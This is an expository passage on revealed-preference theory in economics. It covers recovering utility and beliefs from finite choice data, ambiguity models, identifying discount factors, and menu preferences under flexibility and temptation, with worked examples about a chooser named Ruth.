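For acts that pay in money, Chambers and colleagues assume that all prizes lie between a smallest sum a and a largest sum b, and set u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Their theorem covers continuous preferences that satisfy two further conditions. First, Ruth must find one act at least as good as another if its lottery in every state is at least as good by ordinary stochastic dominance. Second, she must rank acts that pay the same lottery in every state by expected utility, with a continuous u that never falls as the sum rises. Her ranking of other acts needn't follow expected utility.

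Let V be the utility function over acts that agrees with expected utility whenever an act gives the same lottery in every state. By the theorem, if a sequence of such preferences converges to Ruth's, the corresponding functions u and V converge to hers.

The normalization works because it makes each utility an observable probability. With a = 0 and b = 100 dollars, the utility of 40 dollars is the probability p at which Ruth is indifferent between a sure 40 dollars and a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. If the estimated preferences approach hers, the estimated p must approach her p of 0.6, because any other limit would make her indifferent between 40 dollars and a lottery with the wrong p. A similar argument applies to V, because each act is as good as some sure sum and its value is the utility of that sum.

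This normalization wouldn't suit places at schools, because the analyst wouldn't know in advance which school should get 0 and which should get 1.

Many theories of choice under uncertainty calculate the utility of each state's lottery first and then combine the results. Chambers and colleagues call the function that combines them the aggregator, H. For two states,

V(f) = H(u(f(rain)), u(f(sun))).

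They prove that H converges as well, so the analyst can study Ruth's attitude to risk through u and her treatment of unknown probabilities through H. Under subjective expected utility, H is a weighted average, and they interpret its weights as beliefs. That interpretation still depends on state-independent utility. Both of Ruth's earlier descriptions have the aggregator 0.5x + 0.5y, so even perfect knowledge of H gives the analyst only the products of probability and utility scale, and cannot determine whether her probability is 0.5 or 0.8.

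### Ambiguity

Many people dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Ruth might prefer a 100-dollar bet on a coin toss to a 100-dollar bet that it will rain, and also to a 100-dollar bet that it won't. No single probability of rain explains both choices, because rain and no rain can't both have probabilities below one half.

The multiple-prior model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, gives Ruth a set Π of probabilities and values each act by the worst of them:

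V(f) = min over π in Π of [π(rain)·u(f(rain)) + π(sun)·u(f(sun))].

If her probabilities of rain run from 0.4 to 0.6, she values both bets at 0.4 and the coin toss at 0.5. Variational preferences, a generalization from 2006, let her consider every probability but attach a cost c(π) to each:

V(f) = min over all π of [π(rain)·u(f(rain)) + π(sun)·u(f(sun)) + c(π)].

The lowest cost is zero. If a probability has a high cost, Ruth doesn't take it very seriously. The multiple-prior model is the special case in which the cost is zero inside Π and infinite outside it.

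A single bet may not distinguish the multiple-prior model from the variational model. Let q be the probability of rain, and suppose the variational cost is 2.5 × (q − 0.5)². For a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains, the minimum is at q = 0.3, where the value is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, as in the multiple-prior example. Now suppose that if it rains, the bet instead pays a coin toss for 100 dollars. The multiple-prior value halves to 0.2, but the variational minimum moves to q = 0.4, where the value is 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. Under the variational model, Ruth is less wary when less is at stake. The analyst can detect this by finding, for each bet, a lottery with known probabilities that she likes equally well.

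Chambers and colleagues conclude that people with similar multiple-prior preferences have similar sets of priors, and that an analyst can also recover the parts of a variational representation. Economists use the costs in that representation to describe how much an investor or a policymaker worries that a model is wrong. The range of prizes limits what the analyst can learn about these costs. In the example, no act with prizes between 0 and 100 dollars leads Ruth to use a probability of rain below 0.3, so raising the costs of those probabilities wouldn't change any of her choices.

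*A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) characterizes a model that allows for ambiguity and state-dependent utility together, and for imprecise tastes.

### Why ties matter for acts

So far we have assumed that the estimated preferences converge. To derive convergence from finite data, Chambers and colleagues use their result for estimates that reproduce Ruth's ties as well as her strict choices. Ruth chooses between acts whose lotteries have finitely many prizes, and all the sums and probabilities are fractions. If her preference and the estimates also satisfy the conditions of the utility theorem, u and V converge too.

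Strong rationalization is necessary for this class because ordinary dominance permits thick bands of ties, which single picks can't reveal.

In other domains, the analyst avoided this problem by assuming strict monotonicity with an open dominance relation. That doesn't work for acts that pay money lotteries over a whole interval of sums, because no open relation can capture stochastic dominance there. Suppose one act pays 100 dollars for certain in every state and the other pays nothing, the largest possible difference. If the better act is given a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing, and the worse one is raised to a sure cent, the better act has the larger chance of paying nothing and so no longer dominates. Similarly small changes can break dominance between any two acts. Chambers and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version of their 2021 paper that their conditions for weak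 rationalization exclude some common applications in decision theory.

The experimenter therefore has to find out when Ruth is indifferent. She can let Ruth answer "either", but Ruth has no incentive to say so truthfully, because she is equally happy with both options. The experimenter can also pay a cent extra for one act and then for the other. If Ruth takes whichever act carries the bonus, she is close to indifferent, but she may still have a strict preference worth less than a cent. If the experimenter instead treated every choice as a strict preference, she would wrongly infer a liking for more money in someone who doesn't care about sums above 50 dollars.

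## Comparisons of consumption over time

Ruth's third choice was between 500 dollars now plus another 500 in a year, and 1,050 dollars in six months. Economists usually model such choices with discounted utility, which resembles subjective expected utility with dates in place of states. A stream that pays x₀ now, x₁ next period, x₂ the period after and so on has the value

u(x₀) + δ·u(x₁) + δ²·u(x₂) + …,

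where u is Ruth's utility for money. Her discount factor δ is the weight she gives to utility one period away, relative to utility now, and the more patient she is, the closer it is to 1. To learn δ, the analyst has to separate it from u. Whether pairwise choices allow this depends on how many payments the options contain.

### One payment at a time

Suppose every option is a single dated reward, such as 100 dollars now or 115 dollars next year. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the model's value for x dollars at date t is δᵗ·u(x). In *Time Preference*, Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) showed that choices of this kind don't determine the discount factor δ. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a utility function that fits the same choices.

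To see why, raise the value of a dated reward to some power k greater than 0:

(δᵗ·u(x))ᵏ = (δᵏ)ᵗ·u(x)ᵏ.

Raising positive numbers to a positive power k keeps them in the same order, so a person with discount factor δᵏ and utility uᵏ makes the same choices between dated rewards as a person with discount factor δ and utility u. For example, if Ruth can have 100 dollars now or 115 dollars next year, a discount factor of 0.9 with utility x gives values of 100 and 103.5. A discount factor of 0.81 with utility x² gives 10,000 and about 10,712. Both descriptions predict that she will wait. Setting k = 0.095 raises the discount factor to about 0.99, which makes Ruth look extremely patient even though the predicted choices are the same.

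The analyst can still learn how Ruth ranks dated rewards, because the two descriptions represent the same preference over them, but they imply different degrees of patience.

Sun (2023), in *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles*, points out that most methods of measuring time preferences use single dated rewards, so they can't separate even one discount rate from one parameter for the curvature of utility unless the analyst assumes that utility is linear. Some researchers have instead measured utility from choices between lotteries and then used it to calculate discount factors. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, object that people often violate expected utility, which distorts the measured utilities, and that the utility that explains someone's choices under risk may not explain her choices over time. Sun cites evidence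 for the second objection, including a finding that the curvature of a person's utility under risk is uncorrelated with its curvature over time.

### Two payments in one stream

Streams with more than one payment distinguish the two descriptions. For example, Ruth could choose either 60 dollars now and 60 next year, or 110 dollars now and nothing later.

| Description | 60 now and 60 later | 110 now | Predicted pick |
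|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, u(x) = x | 60 + 54 = 114 | 110 | the two payments |
| δ = 0.81, u(x) = x² | 3,600 + 2,916 = 6,516 | 12,100 | 110 now |

The argument about powers fails here because the model adds utilities across dates, and raising each utility to a power isn't the same as raising their sum to that power. Squaring the utility at each date, for example, changes the ranking of streams. The utility of money is therefore cardinal, as it was for lotteries.

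If the analyst assumes that u(x) = x^α for some positive α, two indifferences are enough to find both α and δ, as Sun notes. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between 90 dollars at both dates, 171 dollars now and 190 dollars next year. Comparing the last two gives δ = 0.9^α, which is all that dated rewards can reveal. Comparing the first two gives 1 + δ = 1.9^α. Substituting for δ, we get

1 + 0.9^α = 1.9^α.

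The left side falls as α grows and the right side rises, so α = 1 is the only solution, and δ must be 0.9.

Near a stream of equal payments, the analyst can learn about δ without assuming a formula for u. If Ruth is due to receive 60 dollars at both dates, an extra cent adds the same utility at either date before discounting, so the rate at which she would exchange small sums between the dates is δ. Sun derives this for any discounted utility model with a smooth u that stays the same over time. The analyst can ask whether Ruth would give up 85 cents now to get an extra dollar next year. She would accept if she had δ = 0.9 and linear utility, but refuse if she had δ = 0.81 and utility x².

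All of these methods assume that money is equally useful at each date. Suppose Ruth expects a baby next year, and a given sum will then have 1.2 times its present utility. If her discount factor is 0.75, a payment next year has a weight of 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and she makes the same choices as someone whose needs don't change and whose discount factor is 0.9. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, with dates instead of states, and asking more questions about streams won't solve it.

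### Recovery with bounded utility

Chambers and colleagues apply their 2021 recovery theorem to a fairly general version of discounted utility. There are finitely many dates, and a stream is worth

δ₁·v(x₁) + … + δ_d·v(x_d).

The discount factors can be any numbers between ε and 1, for a small positive ε that the analyst chooses, so Ruth doesn't have to discount at a constant rate. The analyst also puts Lipschitz bounds on utility, as she did for bundles of goods, so that an extra dollar adds at least a > 0 and at most b to v. With v(0) = 0, the family of utility functions is again compact. Every preference in the class is locally strict, because adding a little money at every date makes a stream strictly better. The conditions for recovery therefore hold.

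The bounds rule out some common utility functions, such as √x. Its slope is infinite at zero and falls below any positive a for large enough sums, so no choice of a and b allows it for all amounts of money. The analyst can avoid this problem by restricting payments to a range. Between 1 and 100 dollars, for example, the slope of √x lies between 0.05 and 0.5.

Ruth's preference determines her discount factors only once their scale is fixed, because doubling v and halving every δ leaves the preference unchanged. The analyst should therefore set the first factor to 1. Compactness of the family of utility functions then ensures that the estimated factors approach Ruth's as the estimated preferences do. Otherwise, some subsequence of the estimated utility functions would converge to a member of the family that had the wrong factors but still represented Ruth's preference. This is impossible when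 v is the same at every date and there are at least two dates, because only one list of factors beginning with 1 can represent a given preference. The analyst can therefore check whether the factors fall at a constant rate.

### Which streams should everyone prefer?

Chambers and colleagues also suggest assuming a dominance relation instead of a formula, and offer two for consumption streams. Both relations are open, so their theorem applies, but each excludes the preferences of some ordinary people.

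The first comparison uses running totals. Stream x dominates stream y if, at every date, x has provided more total consumption so far than y has. Chambers and colleagues say this captures the idea that people prefer more of a good early to less of it later, and the impatience implicit in exponential discounting (discounting at a constant rate).

The following counterexample isn't in their paper. Stream x gives consumption of 3.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at three dates, and stream y gives 1 at each. The running totals are 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 for x, and 1, 2 and 3 for y, so x dominates. Someone who discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.95 and gets utility √c from consuming c values x at about 2.35 and y at about 2.85, so she strictly prefers the dominated stream. She is impatient, but her utility is concave, so she also prefers smoother consumption.

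The relation has the same form as strict stochastic dominance, which compares running totals of probabilities. Comparing running totals works for lotteries because expected utility is linear in probabilities, but discounted utility is linear in payments only if u is linear. An exponential discounter with a smooth u respects the relation only if u′(y) is at least δ·u′(z) for all sums y and z, because otherwise she would sometimes gain by moving money to a later date. With δ = 0.95, the utility of an extra dollar can't vary by more than about 5 per cent between the smallest payment and the largest. An analyst who uses this relation therefore assumes that anyone fairly patient has almost linear utility.

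The second relation is for people who don't care about timing. Chambers and colleagues take the idea from Nishimura, Ok and Quah. Stream x dominates y if the payments in x can be reordered so that x pays more than y at every date. A stream of 10 dollars now and 101 next year therefore dominates one of 100 dollars now and 9 next year, since swapping the first stream's payments gives 101 and 10. But Ruth, with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9, values the first stream at 100.9 and the second at 108.1. Every impatient discounter violates the relation. If she prefers to receive the larger of two sums first, she still does after we add a tiny amount to both payments in the stream she likes less, even though that stream now dominates the other.

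(The formula printed in the paper reorders both streams in the same way. Read literally, it only requires x to pay more than y at every date, which has nothing to do with neutrality about timing.)

The best default is to read dominance literally, so that x dominates y only when x pays more at every date. Strict monotonicity then holds both for an impatient discounter with square-root utility and for someone who is neutral about timing. This is the dominance relation for bundles of goods, with dates in place of goods, so preferences can be recovered in the same way. The disadvantage is that it allows a much wider class of preferences, including those of people who don't discount in any regular way, so the analyst needs to ask more questions.

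### Measuring discounting without utility

Attema and colleagues found a way to measure discount factors without knowing u. In their example, a person is indifferent between an extra 10 dollars a week in weeks 1 to 30 and the same weekly amount in weeks 31 to 65. The two periods must then have the same total discount weight.

This works because there are only two amounts in the comparison. Suppose one stream pays a larger sum α in a set of weeks A and a smaller sum β in all other weeks, and another pays α in the weeks B and β otherwise. Write C(A) for the sum of the discount factors of the weeks in A. The first stream is better by

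[C(A) − C(B)]·[u(α) − u(β)].

The second bracket is positive whatever the shape of u, so Ruth picks the first stream if C(A) is larger than C(B).

We can apply this to the two descriptions of Ruth that we couldn't tell apart using dated rewards. Suppose she chooses between 10 dollars in each of the first two periods and 10 dollars in each of the next three. If δ = 0.9, the discount weights sum to 1.9 and about 2.2, so she takes the later payments. If δ = 0.81, they sum to 1.81 and about 1.62, so she takes the earlier ones. The analyst can therefore tell the two descriptions apart from her choice, without knowing whether 10 dollars has a utility of 10 or 100.

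Attema and colleagues recruited 104 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded seven who answered erratically, leaving 97. At least two of those seven had ignored all future payments because they had no bank account. The students first chose between weekly payments up to some week and the same weekly payments from then until week 52. The week at which a student switched divides the year into two parts with equal weight for that student. Four further questions divided the parts in the same way. In each of the five sessions, one student received the outcome of one choice by bank transfer on the stated dates, and these five earned an average of €290.

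| Share of the year's total weight | Week reached with no discounting | Average week in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| 1/4 | 13 | 11.47 |
| 1/2 | 26 | 24.47 |
| 3/4 | 39 | 37.77 |
| 7/8 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

All five averages are earlier than they would be without discounting, so the students were impatient on average.

The same students also answered questions of the traditional kind. They compared €90 in week 3 with a larger single payment in a later week, and valued 20 lotteries from which the researchers estimated their utility. Both methods gave an annual discount rate of 35 per cent, but they agreed much less about individual students. The correlation between the two methods' measures of a student's impatience was only about 0.25. Impatience was related to the curvature of the student's utility under the traditional method but not under the new one, which suggests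 that errors in measuring utility were affecting the traditional estimates.

The new method assumes separability, meaning that a payment common to two streams doesn't affect the choice between them. To test this, the researchers asked directly for the midpoint of the middle half of the year, which should be the same week as the midpoint of the whole year if separability holds. The two weeks differed significantly on average, but they were identical for 54 of the 97 students and at most one week apart for 80. A second test did not reject separability.

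A more serious worry is that people may discount large sums less than small ones. Attema and colleagues acknowledge that, if so, their measurements hold only for amounts close to those they used. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, tested whether discounting is independent of the amount by fixing the sums of money and varying the delays. When they assumed independence, they classified more than half of their sample as exponential discounters, but they rejected that assumption for 68 per cent of the sample, in favour of discounting that depends on the amount. Sun, who measured people's indifference curves between payments at two dates without assuming discounted utility, also found that the median subject discounted larger sums less. Such people have no single discount factor, although the analyst can still recover their ranking of streams.

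The students' streams also began at the end of week 1 and never included an immediate payment, so the experiment couldn't detect a special preference for immediate rewards. Attema and colleagues say the method could test for this with payments at the start of each week. They consider it less useful for decisions about infrequent payments. In *Time for Tea*, Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues propose risk equivalents, another method that avoids the problem of utility. It needs only a single measure, and they used it in a field experiment in India to measure discounting for money and for tea. Unlike the method with weekly payments, it relies on a theory of choice under risk, though they show that it remains valid under several extensions of discounted expected utility.

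### How many answers an analyst needs

The recovery theorem doesn't specify how many questions are enough. Chase and Prasad (2019), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, answer this for several models of discounting, using a standard from computer science called probably approximately correct learning. The analyst sees Ruth's choices from pairs of streams generated by an unknown random process, and wants to be confident that her estimate will predict a high proportion of Ruth's choices from new pairs generated the same way.

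The number of answers the analyst needs depends on how flexible the model is. The usual measure of flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of pairs for which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the model. If a model can fit any answers to 50 questions, she cannot use those answers to test the model. The number of answers needed for a given accuracy and confidence grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from a term that depends only on the confidence.

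Chase and Prasad assume that payments enter the sum directly, so that u(x) = x. If the discount factors can be any decreasing list of numbers between 0 and 1, the VC dimension for T dates is between T − 1 and T + 1. If Ruth discounts exponentially, the VC dimension grows only logarithmically in T. It also grows logarithmically under hyperbolic discounting, where a payment t periods away has weight 1/(1 + αt), and under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where every future payment is multiplied by an extra factor β below 1.

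Their proof treats each comparison as a polynomial in δ. For the choice between 500 dollars now plus 500 in a year and 1,050 dollars in six months, with δ as the discount factor for six months, the difference in value is

500 − 1,050δ + 500δ².

This is zero at δ ≈ 0.73 and nowhere else between 0 and 1, so Ruth takes the two payments if her discount factor is below 0.73 and the single payment if it is above. Other comparisons have more than one switching point. Someone choosing between 72 dollars now plus 100 in two years and 170 dollars in one year will take the 170 only if her annual discount factor is between 0.8 and 0.9, so people who are more or less patient than that will choose the two payments.

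With T dates, each polynomial has at most T − 1 roots, and n comparisons divide the possible values of δ at no more than n(T − 1) points. So Ruth's answers can form at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns, while fitting every pattern would require 2ⁿ. With 52 weekly payments, eight comparisons allow up to 409 patterns, more than the 256 needed, but nine allow at most 460 of the 512 needed. The VC dimension of exponential discounting is therefore at most 8, compared with at least 51 for arbitrary decreasing factors. The extra parameter in quasi-hyperbolic discounting raises the upper limit only to 13.

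An analyst who can choose her own questions does better still. Chase and Prasad show that binary search finds the discount factor to within ε using a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), however many dates there are. For example, she can offer a choice between 100 dollars next year and a smaller sum now, choosing the smaller sum each time so that the answer halves the range of possible discount factors.

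But these are single dated rewards, and the search works only because the analyst assumes linear utility. If Ruth's discount factor is 0.81 and her utility is x², she will switch at 90 dollars, and the analyst will wrongly report a discount factor of 0.9.

One remedy is to combine the two approaches. If every payment is either α or β, as in the Rotterdam experiment, the analyst can set u(β) = 0 and u(α) = 1 without assuming anything about the shape of u. Each stream is then a list of zeros and ones, its value is exactly linear in those numbers, and the upper bounds on the VC dimension still apply. However, there are only finitely many such streams for a given number of dates, so the analyst can narrow δ to an interval but not to a point, unless time is divided into shorter periods.

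### Streams that never end

With infinitely many dates, the recovery theorem's assumption of local compactness can fail. Suppose the distance between two streams is again the largest difference between their payments in any year. One stream pays 100 dollars a year forever, and for each n, another pays the same plus one extra cent in year n only. Each of these other streams is one cent from the original, but any two of them are also one cent apart, so no subsequence converges. The same is true for any smaller amount, so no neighborhood of the original stream is compact.

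The analyst could instead say that streams converge if their payments converge at each date separately. If all payments lie between 0 and 100 dollars, the domain is then compact, but the dominance relation "pays more at every date" is no longer open. For example, a perpetual stream of 60 dollars a year dominates a perpetual stream of 50 dollars a year. If the payments of 60 dollars stop after a million years, the new stream is very close to the original under this definition, but it no longer dominates the stream of 50 dollars.

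The recovery theorem still applies if the analyst assumes exponential discounting with a factor of at most 0.99 and keeps the bounds a and b on the slope of utility. Under these assumptions, payments in the distant future have little effect on the value of a stream, the family of utility functions is compact, and every preference it represents is locally strict. But this notion of convergence excludes anyone who cares only about the long-run average payment. She is indifferent between no money and 100 dollars a year for n years followed by nothing, however large n is, yet she strictly prefers 100 dollars a year forever to no money. Her preference isn't continuous, and it can't be the limit of the analyst's estimates.

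## Comparisons of menus

Ruth's fourth choice was between a restaurant that serves only fish and one that serves fish and steak. If she knew what she would want at dinner, each menu would be worth as much to her as its best dish. A menu with both dishes would then be exactly as good as the better of a fish-only menu and a steak-only menu.

Suppose instead that Ruth would pay a little extra for a menu with both dishes rather than either dish alone. She apparently doesn't know yet which she will want. If she would instead pay extra for a menu with only fish rather than both dishes, she seems to expect that steak would tempt her. The analyst can't learn either of these things from her order at the table. If she orders fish, the analyst learns that fish was at least as good as steak that evening, but not whether she had expected to want it or struggled to resist the steak.

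### Keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who find a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He also assumed that if adding soup to a menu doesn't improve it, adding soup still doesn't improve it after other dishes join the menu. Under these conditions, the value of a menu m is

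V(m) = Σ over s of [max over b in m of U(b, s)].

Each s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the utility of dish b under that taste. Ruth chooses between menus as if she will learn her taste before she orders and then pick the best dish for it. The analyst doesn't need to list the possible tastes in advance, because they are part of the representation.

Many different lists of tastes can represent the same preference. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three dishes, in which someone always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Lists A and B below both represent this preference.

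| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two lists of tastes can rank menus in the same order even if they have no taste in common. Suppose menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under list A, and 3, 5 and 6 under list B. Both lists then rank larger menus higher, but they share no taste, because two dishes are tied under every taste in A and no dishes are tied under any taste in B.

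### Menus of lotteries

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries over dishes. Suppose one menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and a longer menu adds a coin toss between fish and steak. With list A, the addition is never useful, so both menus are worth 5. With list B, the addition helps under taste B2, where it has a utility of 1.5 and the other two options have a utility of 1, so the longer menu is worth 5 and the shorter one 4.5. If Ruth would pay to add the second coin toss to the menu, list A is wrong.

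Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of future tastes is unique if there are finitely many tastes and each ranks lotteries by expected utility. Ruth's preference over menus must be complete, transitive and continuous, and she must not be indifferent among all menus. The only other requirement is that she doesn't care whether she may toss a coin to choose from a menu. The analyst can therefore treat every menu as convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its lotteries.

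Lotteries help the analyst work out which tastes Ruth expects to have. In the triangle of lotteries over three dishes, a convex menu is a region. Each taste corresponds to a direction, and the best lottery for that taste is the point of the menu furthest in that direction. If the analyst removes a thin slice from one side of a menu, Ruth is worse off only under tastes that would have led her to choose from the slice. If she doesn't mind losing that slice or similar slices from other menus, she doesn't expect any taste in that direction. By testing slices in every direction, the analyst can find all the tastes she does expect. Menus of plain dishes don't allow this because the analyst can only add or remove whole corners of the triangle.

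If Ruth's preference also satisfies independence, her ranking of two menus doesn't change when the analyst mixes both with a third menu in the same proportion. The value of a menu is then a weighted sum,

V(m) = Σ over s of μ(s) · [max over p in m of U_s(p)],

where p is a lottery and U_s(p) is its expected utility under taste s. If longer menus are always at least as good, every weight μ(s) is positive, and the analyst can scale the weights to add up to one and read them as probabilities.

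The analyst can now compare people's sets of future tastes. If Ruth values every additional option that her brother values, her set must contain all of his.

However, a person may want flexibility without expecting her tastes to change. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines someone who leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt. Under the usual independence and continuity assumptions, any indecisiveness makes her prefer flexibility. Ruth might want both dishes on the menu because she can't compare them now, but the formula would describe her as expecting several tastes.

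### How likely is each taste?

We can infer from Ruth's menu choices which tastes she expects, but not how probable she thinks each one is, because giving a taste a higher probability affects her choices in the same way as giving it a larger utility scale. The same was true of bets on the weather. Suppose she expects to be in the mood for either steak or fish, and the dish she isn't in the mood for has a utility of 0. Here are two descriptions of her.

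| | Probability of steak mood | Utility of steak in that mood | Probability of fish mood | Utility of fish in that mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Second description | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10 |

In both cases, each dish alone is worth 2 and the menu with both dishes is worth 4. Choices between menus cannot distinguish the two cases, even if the menus contain lotteries.

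*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) adds data on what people later choose from their menus. If Ruth orders steak on 80 per cent of the evenings when both dishes are available, only the second description fits. Her orders alone wouldn't be enough either, because they show how often each mood occurs but not how much each dish matters to her in it. Combining her menu choices with her orders gives unique probabilities for the moods, and utilities that the analyst can compare across them. The analyst can then say, for example, that losing the fish on a fish evening lowers Ruth's utility four times as much as losing the steak on a steak evening.

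Ahn and Sarver show that the two kinds of data fit together under two conditions:

1. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, Ruth sometimes chooses that option from the longer menu.
2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not merely to break a tie, adding it makes the menu strictly better.

To rule out ties in condition 2, the analyst checks that Ruth still sometimes chooses the option after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu.

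If only condition 1 holds, she has some tastes she failed to foresee. She might refuse to pay to have steak on the menu and then order it one evening in five. If only condition 2 holds, she may value options she never uses, perhaps because she likes having a choice for its own sake.

The conditions concern which tastes Ruth foresees, not whether she judges their probabilities correctly. Suppose she thinks the two moods are equally likely but in fact wants steak 80 per cent of the time. Both conditions hold, and the analyst wrongly concludes that she believes the probability of wanting steak is 0.8. The method identifies her beliefs only by assuming that she predicts herself accurately. Ahn and Sarver also acknowledge that she may learn about an unforeseen taste when it first occurs, so her preference over menus may change while the analyst is still collecting data.

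The analyst could use money to measure the belief itself. Dekel and colleagues suggest assuming that Ruth's utility for money doesn't depend on her mood. A small discount on steak then benefits her only when she orders steak. If she considers a discount of 10 cents on steak as good as one of 8 cents on every dish, she expects to order steak with probability 0.8. The analyst could compare this probability with her later orders to check whether she predicts them correctly. Dekel and colleagues only sketch the idea and leave open which conditions on choices would justify it.

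Another approach uses events that the analyst can observe. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, lets the choice of menu depend on such events, and *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses a formula in which the events affect the probability of each taste but not the utilities. Suppose Ruth considers rain and sun equally likely, and her choices give the steak and fish moods weights of 2 and 2 in the rain, and 1 and 6 in the sun. Each weight is a probability times a utility scale that doesn't depend on the weather. Since the probabilities must add up to one in both kinds of weather, the scales must be 2.5 for steak and 10 for fish. The probability of a steak mood is then 0.8 in the rain and 0.4 in the sun. The calculation would fail if the weather had no effect on her moods, because rain and sun would give the same equation for the scales.

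### Recovery from finitely many choices

Chambers and colleagues apply their 2021 recovery theorem to convex menus of lotteries. Every lottery on a menu gives each prize a positive probability, and every menu has a non-empty interior. With three prizes, the second condition means that a menu must have some area, so it can't be a point or a line. The distance between menus is the Hausdorff distance, as it was for preferences.

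The theorem requires a dominance relation between menus. Chambers and colleagues define one menu as dominating another if every expected-utility maximizer who already knew her taste, except those indifferent among all lotteries, would strictly prefer the first menu. In the triangle, this means that the dominated menu lies inside the other with some margin on every side.

The margin is necessary. A menu with salad and burger doesn't dominate a menu with only salad, because someone who dislikes burgers gains nothing from the addition. If the analyst treated a menu as dominating every smaller menu it contains, the relation wouldn't be open. The two menus might share part of their boundary, and moving that part of the larger menu inwards even slightly would leave some of the smaller menu outside it. With a margin on all sides, small enough changes to either menu don't affect dominance.

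Every menu also has nearby menus above and below it. Mixing a menu with a little of the whole triangle enlarges it on every side, and shrinking it slightly towards an interior point makes it smaller on every side. The conditions of the theorem therefore hold for all preferences that are Grodal-transitive and respect this dominance relation. These preferences include all those given by the weighted sum with positive weights, since a dominant menu is better under each taste.

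The theorem guarantees that the analyst's estimates approach Ruth's ranking of menus, but they may still give the wrong number of future tastes. Suppose Ruth expects two tastes, and each estimate adds a third with a weight of 1/k. If none of the questions so far was an exact tie, a small enough weight will fit all her answers. As k grows, the estimates converge to Ruth's preference, but each still includes a taste she doesn't expect. The analyst can reasonably ignore a taste with a tiny weight, but she can't conclude from a finite set of answers that Ruth gives it no weight.

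One-option menus are outside the domain, because a single point has no smaller menu inside it to dominate. Ruth's original choice is also outside it, because the fish restaurant offers a single point at a corner of the triangle and the other restaurant offers a line along one edge. The analyst has to replace these menus with small shapes near the corner and along the edge. If Ruth's preference is continuous over all menus and she strictly prefers one restaurant, she will also prefer the corresponding shape once both shapes are close enough to the original menus. However, the analyst doesn't know how close they need to be.

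### A tempted diner

The dominance relation also excludes people who would rather have fewer options. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed the standard model of such people in 2001. Each option x has a utility u(x), which is what it is worth when there is nothing else on the menu, and a temptation v(x). A menu is worth

V(m) = max over x in m of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in m of v(y).

The diner chooses the option with the highest u + v. If it isn't the most tempting option on the menu, the difference in temptation is her cost of self-control.

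Suppose salad has utility 3 and temptation 0, and burger has utility 1 and temptation 4. The salad-only menu is worth 3 + 0 − 0 = 3. From the menu with both, the diner orders the burger, because 1 + 4 is more than 3 + 0. That menu is worth the burger's total minus the highest temptation on the menu, or 5 − 4 = 1. A burger-only menu is also worth 1. If the burger's temptation is only 1, she orders the salad, and the menu with both is worth 3 − 1 = 2. She resists the burger but would still prefer a menu without it.

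To test the dominance relation on her, we need menus with an interior. With two dishes, a lottery is a chance of getting the burger, and a convex menu is a range of chances. Suppose the short menu offers any chance from 2 to 3 per cent, and the long menu any chance from 1 to 99 per cent. The long menu dominates because it offers a lower chance of a burger to those who prefer salad and a higher chance to those who prefer burgers.

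| Burger's temptation | Value of the short menu | Value of the long menu |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 2.00 |

The diner strictly prefers the short menu whether she gives in or resists, so her preference isn't in the admissible class. The analyst will notice this as soon as she offers the diner these two menus, because no preference in the class is consistent with choosing the short one.

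The uniqueness result of Dekel and colleagues covers tempted people because it allows tastes to have negative weights. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the taste u + v has a positive weight and the taste v has a negative one. The result requires menus of lotteries, because with menus of plain dishes the same taste can have a positive weight in one representation and a negative weight in another.

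Finite data can also be enough if the analyst assumes Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. Chambers and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their test for families of utility functions. The analyst normalizes u as she did for lotteries over schools, and assumes that v is at most, say, 100 times as large. The resulting family of functions V is compact, and each preference is locally strict by the same mixing argument as for expected utility. This approach doesn't use a dominance relation, so the domain can include one-option menus.

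Without the limit on v, the diner's preference isn't continuous. If temptation grows without bound, she always takes the most tempting option, however small the difference in temptation. A tiny change in a lottery can then change what she takes and make the value of the menu jump. Economists usually model people who fail to stick to their plans as always giving in.

The formula is restrictive in other ways. It implies what Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness, which says that combining two menus never gives a menu better than the better one or worse than the worse one. This rules out Ruth's wish to have both fish and steak available. It also rules out a case that Dekel and colleagues describe, in which someone fears she might crave either sweet or salty food. She may prefer a menu with a healthy snack and only one of the tempting ones, whether sweet or salty, to a menu with all three.

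### Experiments on temptation

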